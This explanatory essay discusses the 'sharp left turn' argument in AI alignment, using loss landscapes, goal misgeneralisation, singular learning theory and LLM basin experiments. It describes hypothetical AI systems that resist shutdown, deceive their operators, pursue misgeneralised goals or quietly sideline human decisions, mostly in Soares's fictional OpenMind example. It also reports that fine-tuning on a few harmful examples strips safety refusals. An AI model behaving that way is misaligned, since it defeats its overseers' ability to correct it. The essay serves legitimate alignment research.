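# The sharp left turn, loss landscapes and capability gains made outside gradient descent

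## What is the sharp left turn, and what is a loss landscape?

The sharp left turn is a predicted event in the development of artificial intelligence. An AI system's abilities start to work in areas far beyond what it was trained on, but its alignment, meaning the fit between what the system pursues and what its developers intended, does not carry over to those areas. Nate Soares introduced the name in his essay *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), written while he was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the later debate, has a reference page called *Sharp Left Turn*, which places the event "as an AI trains". Soares's essay is less definite about whether it happens during training.

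Some researchers have since restated the prediction as a claim about the geometry of training. In this loss-landscape version, training pulls strongly towards capable systems, with no comparable pull towards the intended goals. A very small example can explain the few machine learning ideas this version uses.

### Weights, loss and valleys

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Once the weights have values, the network turns any input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output. Training is the search for weights that give good outputs. For each training example, a formula compares the network's output with the right answer and returns a penalty, which is zero for a perfect answer and larger for worse ones. The average penalty is the loss. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write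 it as

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where θ stands for all the weights together, xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th input and its right answer, n is the number of examples, f is the network and ℓ is the penalty.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if each weight grew a little. These slopes together are the gradient. The computer then shifts every weight slightly in the downhill direction. In practice, it estimates the slopes from a random batch of examples at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

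Take a network with two weights, u and v, whose output is u × v × x, and give it a single training example: input 1, right answer 1. With half the squared error as the penalty, the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, study this problem and its larger relatives because they already share several awkward features with real networks. One step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows, with η as the step size:

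new u = u − η(uv − 1)v

new v = v − η(uv − 1)u

Starting from u = 2 and v = 0, with η = 0.1, the numbers run like this:

| Step | u | v | uv | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.022 |
| Limit | 2.04 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

The pairs (1, 1), (4, ¼) and (100, 0.01) fit just as perfectly as (2.04, 0.49). Training that starts at (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1).

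If u runs east and v runs north on a map, the loss landscape is the surface whose height at each point is the loss. The perfect fits form the floor of a valley, a long curve where uv = 1 and the height is zero. Gradient descent behaves much like a ball that rolls down the valley side and stops on the floor at a point that depends on where it started.

There is a second valley, since two negative weights can also multiply to 1. With small enough steps, a start where u + v is positive leads to the first valley and a start where u + v is negative leads to the second. Each half of the map is a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to a given place. Weights that start exactly on the dividing line move to (0, 0) and stay there, because the gradient there is zero even though the loss is still ½. But Liang and Montúfar proved that near the largest step size that still works, tiny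 changes to the start can send the weights to perfect fits that are very far apart.

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a process approaches from many starting points. The valley floor is an attractor of gradient descent. But a process can have an attractor without lowering any loss. In some models of predators and prey, the two populations settle into the same repeating cycle from many starting numbers. No loss that depends only on the populations could keep falling around that cycle, because it would have to return to its starting value when the populations did.

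Real networks can have billions of weights or more, and their loss landscapes have valleys too. Part of the reason is the number of weights. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) points out that with K weights and N training examples, the loss imposes at most N constraints. If K is much larger than N, the weights can move locally in at least K − N directions without changing the loss. The toy network has K = 2 and N = 1, which leaves one direction, along the valley floor. Researchers have also found curved paths of low loss between solutions that looked separate, and Huang and Deng conclude that wide, connected valleys describe the landscape better than isolated bowls.

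In the toy network, every point on a valley floor computes the same function, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. It does matter in real networks, because two networks can have the same training loss and do quite different things with a new input. Yunis (2026) notes in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that the landscape has many minima, often infinitely many, and that only some of them generalise well, meaning they work on inputs from outside the training set.

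### Soares's argument

Soares guesses that some team will eventually get an AI that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so threaten the whole world more or less by itself. It probably won't need training in its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He also guesses that its alignment will turn out to be shallow "in the same stroke".

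He illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its systems in video games and simulated environments. OpenMind finds it easy to get them to pursue an objective that the operators described in English. It trains them to accept shutdown by teaching them to let characters marked as operators remove them from a game, and to keep their side effects small by teaching them not to strip-mine in Minecraft. They also learn to answer moral dilemmas as well as any other question. OpenMind concludes from these results that alignment was easy.

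Then one system undergoes a sharp left turn. OpenMind had earlier trained it to stop convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that correction still works in the new conditions. But the shutdown training fails, and the system starts trying to avoid shutdown, deceiving its operators where that helps.

Soares explains the difference by saying that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". Many different training environments teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons reflect a simple logical structure, just as countless facts about apples in bags reflect the laws of arithmetic. A system that learns enough of the lessons learns the structure itself. But the well has a "free parameter", which is whatever the system is optimising for. Prediction and planning help with nearly any objective, so becoming more competent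 doesn't select one, and Soares sees no equally strong well that would pull the system towards the objective its developers prefer.

Soares also thinks the slide actively undermines a trained habit of accepting shutdown. A system with almost any goal will do better at it if it keeps running, so competence itself gives the system a reason to resist shutdown. He expects that reason to override the habit, much as properly learning arithmetic corrects a habitual mistake in sums. This is a stronger claim than the one about the free parameter, which might land on the right value through luck or careful training because no such reason works against it.

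The essay offers little support for all this, and Soares admits he is "flatly summarizing" his point rather than arguing for it. He also concedes that his view is inconvenient to test. He says that good answers to moral questions don't count against it, and that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the warning evidence he expects has already arrived. He does say that some things could change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence.

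Some readers raised objections in the comments under Soares's essay. One asked why a system wouldn't learn to do superhuman science well before it learned to pursue goals coherently, even if the same structure lies behind both. The reader pointed out that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, yet humanity's command of energy has not let anyone produce matter in bulk. Another reader suspected that ways of weighing values against one another also form an attractor, one stronger than the attractor for capabilities.

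### Why goals might go uncorrected

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at MIRI, gave a reason the same month in *AGI Ruin* (2022) why the goal would be a free parameter. He argues that when a system has a false belief, "reality hits back": its predictions fail, the loss rises, and a gradient update corrects the belief. Gradient updates correct faulty methods of forming beliefs in the same way. These corrections all push in the same direction, because there is roughly one right answer about what the world is like. But a goal that produces the right behaviour on every training case adds nothing to the loss, however badly it would turn out elsewhere, so gradient descent doesn't correct it.

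A second two-weight model shows this exactly. A simulated mouse scores every square of a maze and walks to the square with the highest score. The score is p if the square holds the cheese, plus q if the square is the corner. In training the cheese is always in the corner, and the correct score for that square is 1. The loss is then ½(p + q − 1)², which is zero whenever p + q = 1. That includes (p, q) = (1, 0), a mouse that goes for cheese, and (0, 1), a mouse that goes for corners. The loss has the same slope for both weights, so every training step changes p and q by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. The mouse therefore keeps whatever lean towards the cheese or the corner it had before training.

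*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a more realistic version, in which a simulated mouse also learned to find cheese that was usually or always in the corner. All the training methods scored well on levels where the cheese was in the corner. On levels where it was elsewhere, some of the trained mice missed the cheese and reached the corner instead, although no training method had ever rewarded reaching the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines it as an agent doing very badly at the intended goal on new inputs while remaining robustly capable at some other goal.

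Developers can easily fix the mouse's case by putting the cheese somewhere else in a few training levels. The loss in those levels then depends on p alone, so only (1, 0) still fits. Yudkowsky's asymmetry therefore covers only goals that fit the training cases equally well, and its importance depends on whether developers can add cases that distinguish them. He thinks they can't where it matters most, because nobody can let a powerful system try to kill its operators, observe the result and assign a loss. Training therefore has to take place in safe conditions, and the goal has to carry over to dangerous ones. He adds that general competence has a relatively simple core and alignment doesn't, which would make the right goal harder for training to find in the first place.

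Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, explains the asymmetry between capabilities and alignment in terms of ground truth. An AI can test against the world whether an idea is true or a plan works, but it has no comparable test for whether an outcome is good. He also describes the opposite view, which he attributes to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. On this view, it is usually easier to tell what people want than to work out how to achieve it. Byrnes, for example, is against making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one, and an AI that had learned human preferences could likewise apply them to things it couldn't yet do. He thinks much depends on how robust the AI's motivation is. Real obedience could guide an AI through many situations, but it might not last in an AI that keeps finding new ideas and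 options for itself.

### Three questions to keep apart

In the OpenMind story, a system becomes far more capable, acts on the wrong goal and resists correction at about the same time. These are three separate developments, and evidence about one may be very weak evidence about the others.

Gradient updates are the obvious way for a system to gain a new capability. It can also improve at a task through material in its input while its weights stay fixed, or through notes and tools it makes for itself.

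The process that determines a system's goals may differ from the one that gives it its skills. A system might learn a skill from a manual in its input after training has already fixed what it will use the skill for. Or it might learn the skill in training, then change how it uses it after reasoning about its own aims. Even within training, little is known about how successive stages shape an agent's final behaviour, which is partly why *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments each.

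It also matters whether people can still correct the result. A mouse that runs to the wrong square does little harm, and more training fixes it. Soares fears the same fault in a system that can hide it or prevent the retraining. People can't determine which of these situations they are in just from knowing where the capability and the goal came from.

Soares's metaphor of a well doesn't settle where the capabilities come from. He says that natural selection found its way into the same well, and natural selection has no network weights or training loss. Quintin Pope, who rejects the argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), takes its proponents to be predicting that SGD will create an inner learner, which then gains abilities much faster than SGD could add them. A theory of which weights training reaches can test the argument if the well is a basin in weight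 space, but may miss the decisive gains if they come from somewhere else.

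## How does the loss-landscape reading explain the sharp left turn?

On the loss-landscape reading, the sharp left turn depends on which weight settings training reaches and keeps. Soares's well becomes a region of the landscape that training tends to enter, and his free parameter becomes a difference between weight settings that barely changes the loss. Two arguments are meant to show why goals would go wrong in such a landscape. One concerns the direction of the gradient while a network turns into a coherent agent, and the other concerns how firmly training fixes different patterns in the weights.

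### The gradient and the coherent agent

A LessWrong reviewer of Soares's essay thought that many people had missed its point. Those people took the sharp left turn to be just the observation that capabilities have generalised further than alignment, while the reviewer saw a specific mechanism behind it. The reviewer's example is a network trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

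For a while, the network is a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goals. Gradient updates strengthen the rules that help most with the task. Rules for planning ahead and working persistently towards a distant result tend to help, so the network gets better at pursuing goals. This may happen gradually. The network may also switch to behaving as a coherent agent, if gradient updates have been building one in the background while the loose collection still produces the behaviour.

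Either way, the gradient points towards a more capable agent, but not towards one that keeps the goals of the loose collection, because an agent with different goals can score just as well or better. The reviewer adds that a coherent agent would store its goals in a different form, so the old goals would have no influence on the new ones. The parts of the network also compete. A part that is slightly better at planning shapes the whole network, and its goals carry over.

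The loss contains no term for keeping present goals, but that doesn't mean training will change them. In the two-weight model of the mouse, training never altered the lean towards cheese or corners, so a mouse that began with the right goal kept it. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the coherent agent grows out of different parts or stores its goals elsewhere. The reviewer, who admits to not understanding the problem well, gives no example of this happening.

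Developers might also be able to correct a system's goals as its capabilities grow. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that if capabilities grow a little at a time, developers can keep correcting the system as soon as it starts to go wrong. The commenter conceded that this stops working once people can no longer judge whether the system's outputs are good.

### Deep and shallow patterns

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gave a different argument in a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Many separately trained networks seem to learn similar internal representations. They have their data in common, so Murfet thinks structure in the data largely determines the structure inside the network.

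Some patterns explain much more of the data than others. Arithmetic, for example, applies wherever there are things to count. Murfet suspects that training writes such patterns more deeply into the weights, and that reasoning and planning are among them. Most alignment training also works through the data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. The patterns this adds may be less fundamental, and so more fragile. If the data then change a great deal, as they may when people start using the system, Murfet expects these shallower patterns to break first, so that the system would lose its alignment but keep its abilities.

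*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper Murfet later co-wrote, develops the idea. It points out that developers would rather a model didn't learn some deep patterns. One is the usefulness of staying in operation, which a model may pick up from many parts of its data. A superhuman system might also learn that human decisions are comparatively poor, and then quietly sideline people without ever contradicting them.

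There is some evidence that networks learn the bigger patterns first. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work on deep linear networks, which are simplified networks whose layers only multiply and add. These networks learn the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs earliest. Small language models likewise learn pairs of words, then longer phrases, and then structures such as nested brackets. But the patterns a network learns early needn't be the ones that best survive a change in the data. Murfet told AXRP that his story didn't yet have much support, and that the theory would need new measures of how well a structure withstands such a change.

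### The price of complexity

The theory he has in mind is singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It describes Bayesian learning. Gradient descent moves a single set of weights downhill, but a Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every possible set of weights. It starts with a prior, φ(w), and raises or lowers the probability of each setting w according to how well that setting predicts each new example. After n examples, the probability of a region U of weight space is proportional to

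Z(U) = ∫ exp(−n ℓ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over U

where ℓ(w) is the average loss on the examples. A region can therefore gain probability because its best setting has a very low loss, or because it contains a lot of settings that are nearly as good as its best one.

A simple case shows how much the second effect matters. Suppose that changing one weight by an amount w raises the loss by w². The integral of exp(−nw²) is √(π/n), so the region's probability shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) as the examples accumulate. With k such weights, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−k/2). A weight that can change freely without affecting the loss causes no shrinkage at all. Taking minus the logarithm gives

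−log Z(U) ≈ n ℓ(u) + λ(u) log n

where u is the best setting in the region and λ(u), here k/2, is its local learning coefficient. A solution that depends on ten such weights has a coefficient of 5, and one that depends on eight has a coefficient of 4. A low coefficient means that the solution is simple, in the sense that the loss stays low across a broad region around it. Watanabe proved that, under certain technical conditions, the same formula holds for much more awkward shapes, with leftover terms that grow more slowly than log n.

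If two solutions have the same loss, the coefficient determines which one a Bayesian learner will favour, as *Patterning* (2026) argues for competing algorithms in a network. The coefficient can't separate cheese from corners in the mouse example, because the loss is a single squared term and every point on the valley floor has a coefficient of ½. Only the prior can separate them. In a large network, though, one goal may need more machinery than another and so have a higher coefficient.

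Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the training data do single out the intended behaviour. The aligned solution has the lowest loss, but it is complex. A misaligned solution has a slightly higher loss and is simpler. Say its loss is higher by 0.01 and its coefficient is lower by 20. The logarithm of the odds in its favour is then about

20 log n − 0.01n

With natural logarithms, this gives:

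| Examples (n) | Advantage from simplicity | Penalty from loss | Log-odds for the misaligned solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 138 | 10 | +128 |
| 10,000 | 184 | 100 | +84 |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 206 | 300 | −94 |

The misaligned solution remains more probable until n/log n reaches 20/0.01, or 2,000, at about 19,800 examples. The odds reverse abruptly, from more than 10,000 to 1 in favour of the misaligned solution at 18,700 examples to more than 10,000 to 1 against it by 20,900.

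So a perfect specification may not be enough if there are too few examples. Under the formula, the aligned solution becomes more likely than the simpler one with enough data, but only if it has a lower loss. If both fit the training cases equally well, more examples of the same kind make the simpler one ever more likely.

The formula also gives some support to Murfet's argument. A structure that adds 20 to the coefficient becomes worth having at about 19,800 examples if it lowers the average loss by 0.01, and at about 1,460 if it lowers it by 0.1. Patterns that explain more therefore appear sooner. But the calculation assumes that all the examples come from the same source, so it can't show which structures will break when the source changes.

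The loss-landscape reading also can't show that the misaligned solution is the simpler one. If the intended goal were simpler, the same formula would favour it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions, and that a shortcut which works on most training inputs could use far fewer effective parameters. That is plausible, but they don't measure the coefficient of either solution. Murfet warned in the AXRP interview that the Bayesian preference for simplicity isn't a preference for short descriptions, so human values could take thousands of pages to write down without having a high coefficient.

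### A transformer that generalised and then memorised

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) ran the best direct test of this trade-off in ordinary training, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on a problem with two known solutions.

Each training sequence had a hidden task, a list of eight numbers. The transformer received 16 inputs, also lists of eight numbers, each followed by an output. To compute the output, each input number was multiplied by the matching task number, and the results were added together with some noise. The transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of tasks, from 1 to 32,768, and one on an unlimited supply. Each transformer had two layers and 2.65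 million weights.

One solution is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the hidden numbers from the examples in the sequence and works for any task. The other is to memorise the training tasks and base predictions on those that fit the examples. Memorising gives the lowest possible loss when the number of tasks is finite. But as the number of tasks grows, there is more to memorise and memorising has less of an advantage over ridge regression.

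With up to 128 tasks, the transformers ended up behaving like memorisers. They ended up close to ridge regression with 362 or more, and somewhere in between with 182 or 256. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first moved towards ridge regression, which lowered their loss on unfamiliar tasks, then turned to memorising, which raised it again. This matches the Bayesian pattern, in which a complex, more accurate solution replaces a simple, less accurate one.

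Carroll and colleagues then estimated the local learning coefficient of the fully trained transformers by measuring how much the loss rose, on average, at nearby weight settings. The memorisers' coefficient increased with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at around the point where the detours began, as it should if the explanation is correct.

The theory doesn't fit the results perfectly. The memorisers' coefficient unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, which may mean that they had only partly learned the memorising solution. The theory also implies that transformers should always move away from ridge regression eventually, but those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues couldn't tell whether those transformers needed more training, lacked the capacity to memorise so much, or behaved differently because gradient descent really differs from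 Bayesian learning. This matters quite a lot for alignment, because if training can get stuck at a simple solution, the reassuring result that enough data will favour the intended one may not carry over to real networks.

The experiment also shows that a simple solution isn't necessarily a bad one. The simple solution was the one that worked on new tasks, and the transformers lost that ability by fitting their training data more closely.

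### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Nobody trains large language models by Bayesian learning, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact only for that case. Researchers hope that training time plays roughly the same role as n in the formula. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory to reinforcement learning, still calls the theory's link to the stages of ordinary training conjectural.

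The evidence for a link has grown, however. Estimates of the coefficient jump at certain moments in training, as a network forms new internal structure. Murfet's group found four or five such stages in language models with about three million weights, and most of them were not visible in the loss curve. Murfet said in 2024, though, that nobody knew whether the same account would hold for very large models. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) lists later experiments that support applying the theory to networks trained in the usual way.

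*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) provides a partial mathematical link too. It studies a version of gradient descent with added random noise. Among weight settings with the minimum loss, the noise moves the weights towards those where more directions leave the loss unchanged, much as Bayesian learning favours low coefficients. The result needs very smooth functions, so it doesn't cover networks built from ReLU units, a common component whose response has a sharp kink.

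### Basins in language models

Another commenter under Soares's essay compared capabilities to the Grand Canyon and alignment with human values to a teacup. It is much easier to land in the canyon, and a teacup is likely to break if something carries it down the canyon's side. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested something close to the second half of this comparison by looking at how far they could move a finished model's weights before it lost an ability. Their "basin" is the region where a test score hardly changes, not a basin of attraction.

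The experiments used three models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with seven or eight billion weights, and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, meaning how the model responded to harmful requests. When the weights were shifted in a random direction, the scores stayed almost the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed. At a noise level of 0.01, more than 90% of random directions left Qwen's safety score unchanged, with 99% confidence.

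In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the one for general ability, and the coding basin was narrower. Safety was clearly more delicate only in Mistral, so the results don't show a general pattern of wide capability basins and narrow safety basins. In every model, even a small step in some directions destroyed every ability, so capabilities aren't robust to all changes either.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, gave results that look more like Murfet's prediction. Chen and colleagues moved Qwen's weights in the directions that three kinds of fine-tuning had taken. Fine-tuning on data similar to the original was about as harmless as random noise, while a general instruction dataset that differed more from the original gave narrower basins. After just ten steps on a dataset of harmful requests, the model learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is". Moving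 the weights in that direction quickly lowered its safety score but left its other scores intact. In an earlier experiment they cite, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on only ten harmful examples raised its share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

The comparison is unfair, though, because the harmful data targeted the model's refusals, and nobody in that experiment tried equally hard to remove its mathematical ability. Refusing harmful requests is also a trained habit, which may reveal little about what a more capable system would pursue.

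*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives one reason such habits can seem to fail suddenly. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the curvature of the landscape, the damage from fine-tuning at first grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. If it grows exactly that fast, training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. But the theorem applies to any skill that meets the assumptions, so it doesn't show that alignment is more fragile than a skill like arithmetic.

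Developers may also be able to widen the basins. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a small GPT-2 model throughout its initial training. The model then tolerated larger weight changes and lost less of its earlier ability during fine-tuning than models trained by the other methods they tried. This suggests that fragility depends partly on how developers train a model, as well as on the patterns in its data.

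### Two algorithms in one basin

Aligned and misaligned algorithms may not occupy separate basins in the loss landscape. *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, a LessWrong essay, argues that different algorithms don't have separate basins in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and much later starts to answer new ones correctly.

Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic, and found that the machinery for the general method had begun to form almost at the start of training. The gradient pointed mostly towards memorising and slightly towards the general method, so the network built both at once. The general method showed in the results only when it was nearly complete. People often imagine instead that such a network drifts around the floor of a memorising basin until it happens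 to reach a better one.

The essay concludes from this that an algorithm with different goals could slowly form inside a network while an apparently aligned one still produced nearly all its behaviour. Widening the aligned basin might not help if the other algorithm could reach a lower loss. This would be a concrete form of the sudden switch described in the review of Soares's essay. The loss-landscape essay leaves open whether large language models develop like the small network in the experiment.

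In the comments, one reader replied that a basin, properly defined, contains only weight settings that run exactly the same algorithm. By that definition, a network that adds a new mechanism has moved to another basin, so it passes through dozens of basins during grokking. Another reader pointed to evidence that networks joined by a straight path of low loss tend to generalise in similar ways, though curved paths can join networks that work quite differently.

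The mathematical idea holds under the strict definition, but basins become much harder to find because plotting the loss is not enough to identify them. The basins that Chen and colleagues found are the kind visible in such a plot, and their sharp edges appear mainly when each answer is scored as right or wrong. When scores were based on the probabilities that the model assigns to answers, the landscape was smooth. Even inside a basin, the model often reached the same correct answer through quite different sentences.

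Grokking is also hard to explain with the free-energy formula, Watanabe's approximation of −log Z. Carroll and colleagues note that the formula's two main terms describe moves from simple solutions to complex ones, whereas grokking goes from a complex solution to a simpler one with equal loss. The smaller terms that the approximation leaves out could account for this, but researchers understand them less well. If a coherent agent emerged in the same way, we couldn't predict when from the trade-off between loss and complexity alone.

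### Weights, data and training time

The loss-landscape reading explains well why training does not fully determine a model's goals. Yudkowsky describes a case in which several goals fit the training data equally well. The reading adds a case in which the data favour the intended goal, but a learner settles on a simpler one until it has seen enough examples. It also replaces Soares's image of a well with quantities that researchers can estimate in small networks, such as the gaps in loss and complexity between two solutions. It explains less well why alignment in particular should break when the data change, because the free-energy formula assumes the data stay the same.

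All these quantities depend on the weights, the training data and the amount of training. In reinforcement learning, the system's own actions also affect the data, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list as a further challenge for the theory. But once training ends, the weights, the training data and the amount of training are fixed. If the finished system then learns a new skill from a manual in its input, its training loss and local learning coefficient do not change.

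## Where did the original argument say the gains would come from?

In his first essay on the sharp left turn, Soares doesn't clearly say where the decisive gains would come from. His fictional company is still training its systems when one of them takes the turn, which suggests that the gains come from ordinary gradient descent. But he also expects the system to do things it was probably never trained to do, and it might manage those by generalising from its training or by continuing to learn on its own.

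In a footnote, Soares says that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly uses its improved abilities to improve its own design, is only one way to take a sharp left turn. He points out that humans far outperform other animals, even though they don't understand or control their own minds well enough to improve themselves this way. He has in mind "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. This defines the turn by what a system can do and leaves open how it gains those abilities.

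In the essay, Soares mentions culture only in a sceptic's reply that perhaps humans pulled ahead simply because they invented culture, and nothing that arises within our existing culture can beat us. He doesn't answer the sceptic. A month later, he used culture as his own main example of where an AI's gains might come from.

### Gains from elsewhere

Soares published his follow-up, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, in July 2022. It discusses about a dozen approaches to alignment, mostly through imaginary conversations with the researchers behind them. He warns that he has probably misunderstood some of their proposals. In two of the conversations, he explicitly replies that an AI's capability gains may not come from training.

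The first is about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. In Soares's version, developers train a second system alongside the AI to decode what the AI knows. The decoder warns them as soon as the AI starts to consider deception. A third system then uses the decoded knowledge to bring out the bad behaviour, so that gradient updates can correct it.

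Soares objects that the AI's recent gains "might not have come from gradient descent", just as humans' technological knowledge built up in their culture rather than their genes. Developers might then be unable to correct the AI by exposing its behaviour to gradients, or at least unable to do so easily and quickly. This would also disrupt the usual reasoning of ELK researchers, who consider one gradient step at a time and ask how to find a good decoder after the step, assuming they had one before it. If the AI learns a great deal between two steps, the decoder must still work after changes that no gradient step made.

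His second objection to ELK applies wherever the gains come from. He imagines scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scans might explain the visual cortex very well, then become much less useful once one species starts to reason about topology. An AI could likewise develop concepts beyond what the decoder can interpret, even if gradient descent had produced all of them.

The other conversation is with Vivek Hebbar, an alignment researcher. In Soares's summary, Hebbar supposes that developers have exactly the right objective and can judge the consequences of the AI's actions well. Each gradient update would then make the AI slightly more capable and slightly better aligned, so enough training should make it both capable and aligned. Soares replies that this assumes all the capability gains come from training. He expects many of them "to come from elsewhere", just as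 a huge number of modern human abilities come from culture and textbooks.

This reply is the best evidence that gains made outside gradient descent matter to his argument. He relied on where the gains come from, and added that denying this would be "simply assuming this hard problem away". He could have argued instead that several goals might fit the training cases equally well, even if the developers scored every case correctly. At least one reader noticed this part of the argument only while sketching a way to train an AI to make diamonds, when they realised that the most important gains might come from an inner process that gradient descent couldn't correct.

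### Slopes in a space of abilities

Soares supports the reply by saying that there are "slopes in capabilities-space" that an intelligence can snowball down, gaining abilities but not alignment.

He doesn't define capabilities-space, but a point in it is naturally read as a set of abilities, and a slope as a direction in which each ability makes the next one easier to gain. Someone who can read can learn algebra from a book, then use the algebra to learn physics, all with the same genes. Likewise, a network can learn from its input while its weights are frozen, so capabilities-space can't be the loss landscape, where each point is a setting of the weights.

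It can be hard to say which process deserves the credit for a gain, though. Suppose an AI takes a test before and after some further training, with and without a file of useful notes, and gets these invented scores:

| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 25 |
| After training | 30 | 70 |

Training alone adds 10 points and the notes alone add 5, but together they add 50. The other 35 points depend on both, because the training taught the AI to use the notes well. The notes seem to add 40 points if the training comes first, and the training seems to add 45 if the notes come first.

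Textbooks work this way too, since they are useless to an animal that can't learn to read. Soares's claim can therefore hold even if gradient descent contributed a lot to the gains, as long as a large part of them arrives without a further update. In the example, an AI that has finished training goes from 30 to 70 as soon as it gets the notes, and its developers have had no chance to correct it at the higher level.

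### Ways to improve without a gradient update

Soares says little about how an AI would do this, beyond the comparison with culture. Other alignment researchers have suggested several mechanisms.

An AI could search through possible plans as it runs, reason about how to think better, or direct other AIs to do parts of a task. It could also write documents for itself, or test many prompts to find the ones that make it work best. One of Soares's readers later said this had become much easier to imagine, because a language model can now save knowledge, strategies and code to a database.

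Steady growth in an AI's memory could still produce a sudden change. Alignment methods might appear to work until the AI's stored knowledge passes some critical point, then fail. Developers could try to restrict its memory, but the AI may still retain information if people use its outputs in the world and the results appear in its later inputs. For example, an AI that edits a company's website could later read its own edits.

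Gradient descent could also find a general method of learning that replaces many narrow rules of thumb. The AI would then learn much faster with this method than it had through gradient descent. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* treats this mechanism as the core of the argument, but a system could also improve just by getting access to memory, without any new method of learning.

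A prompt could let a network use abilities it already has. For instance, an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field might let it do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day's worth. Most of the skill would have come from gradient descent during pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training. But the skill would become usable only later, when alignment methods that work through gradient updates would no longer apply.

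A researcher who works on ELK told Soares that such mechanisms were familiar and that some posed real problems, but that none seemed to change the situation fundamentally. The researcher's group writes down specific ways an AI's abilities could extend far beyond its training, such as longer chains of valid deduction or trial and error in an unfamiliar environment, and then asks whether a proposed alignment method would extend equally far. The researcher complained that Soares's "capabilities well" was too vague for this kind of check.

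Another commenter defended Soares by arguing that describing the problem concretely may be the hard part. That may be true, but Soares hasn't given an example in which a specific capability gain made outside training defeats ELK. His reply shows that the plan relies on an assumption about where gains come from, but not that the plan fails whenever the assumption is false.

### Does the argument need these gains?

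The wider argument doesn't depend on gains made outside gradient descent. Yudkowsky's asymmetry in *AGI Ruin* concerns goals that gradient descent fails to correct, so it would apply even to a system that got all its abilities from gradient updates. *AGI Ruin* also includes gains made after training, but these require a system that is already very capable. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently powerful system with even a modest channel to the outside world to "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities", for example by ordering proteins from online laboratories.

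Researchers who later tried to make the sharp left turn more precise divided it into three claims: an AI's abilities extend to many new domains, the alignment methods that used to work stop working, and people can't fix the problem in time. The researchers thought the methods might fail because the AI had gained its abilities in a new way, but they also allowed for an AI that reaches a qualitatively higher level through more of the same training.

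Byrnes organises his review of the debate around autonomous learning, in which an AI works things out for itself and can tell whether its ideas are coherent. Whether an AI learns autonomously is a separate question from whether its weights change, since its own experience could keep updating them as it learns. A commenter on Soares's follow-up described two versions of the future that differ in this way.

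In one version of the argument, gradient descent corresponds to evolution. A network thinks, learns and plans for the equivalent of a billion seconds between updates, so it could take a sharp left turn before the next one. In the other version, the code that people write corresponds to learning within a human lifetime, and that code keeps changing the weights as the AI discovers things. There might then be millions of small turns instead of a single sharp one. Each discovery would almost certainly make the AI more capable, and any of them could disrupt its alignment.

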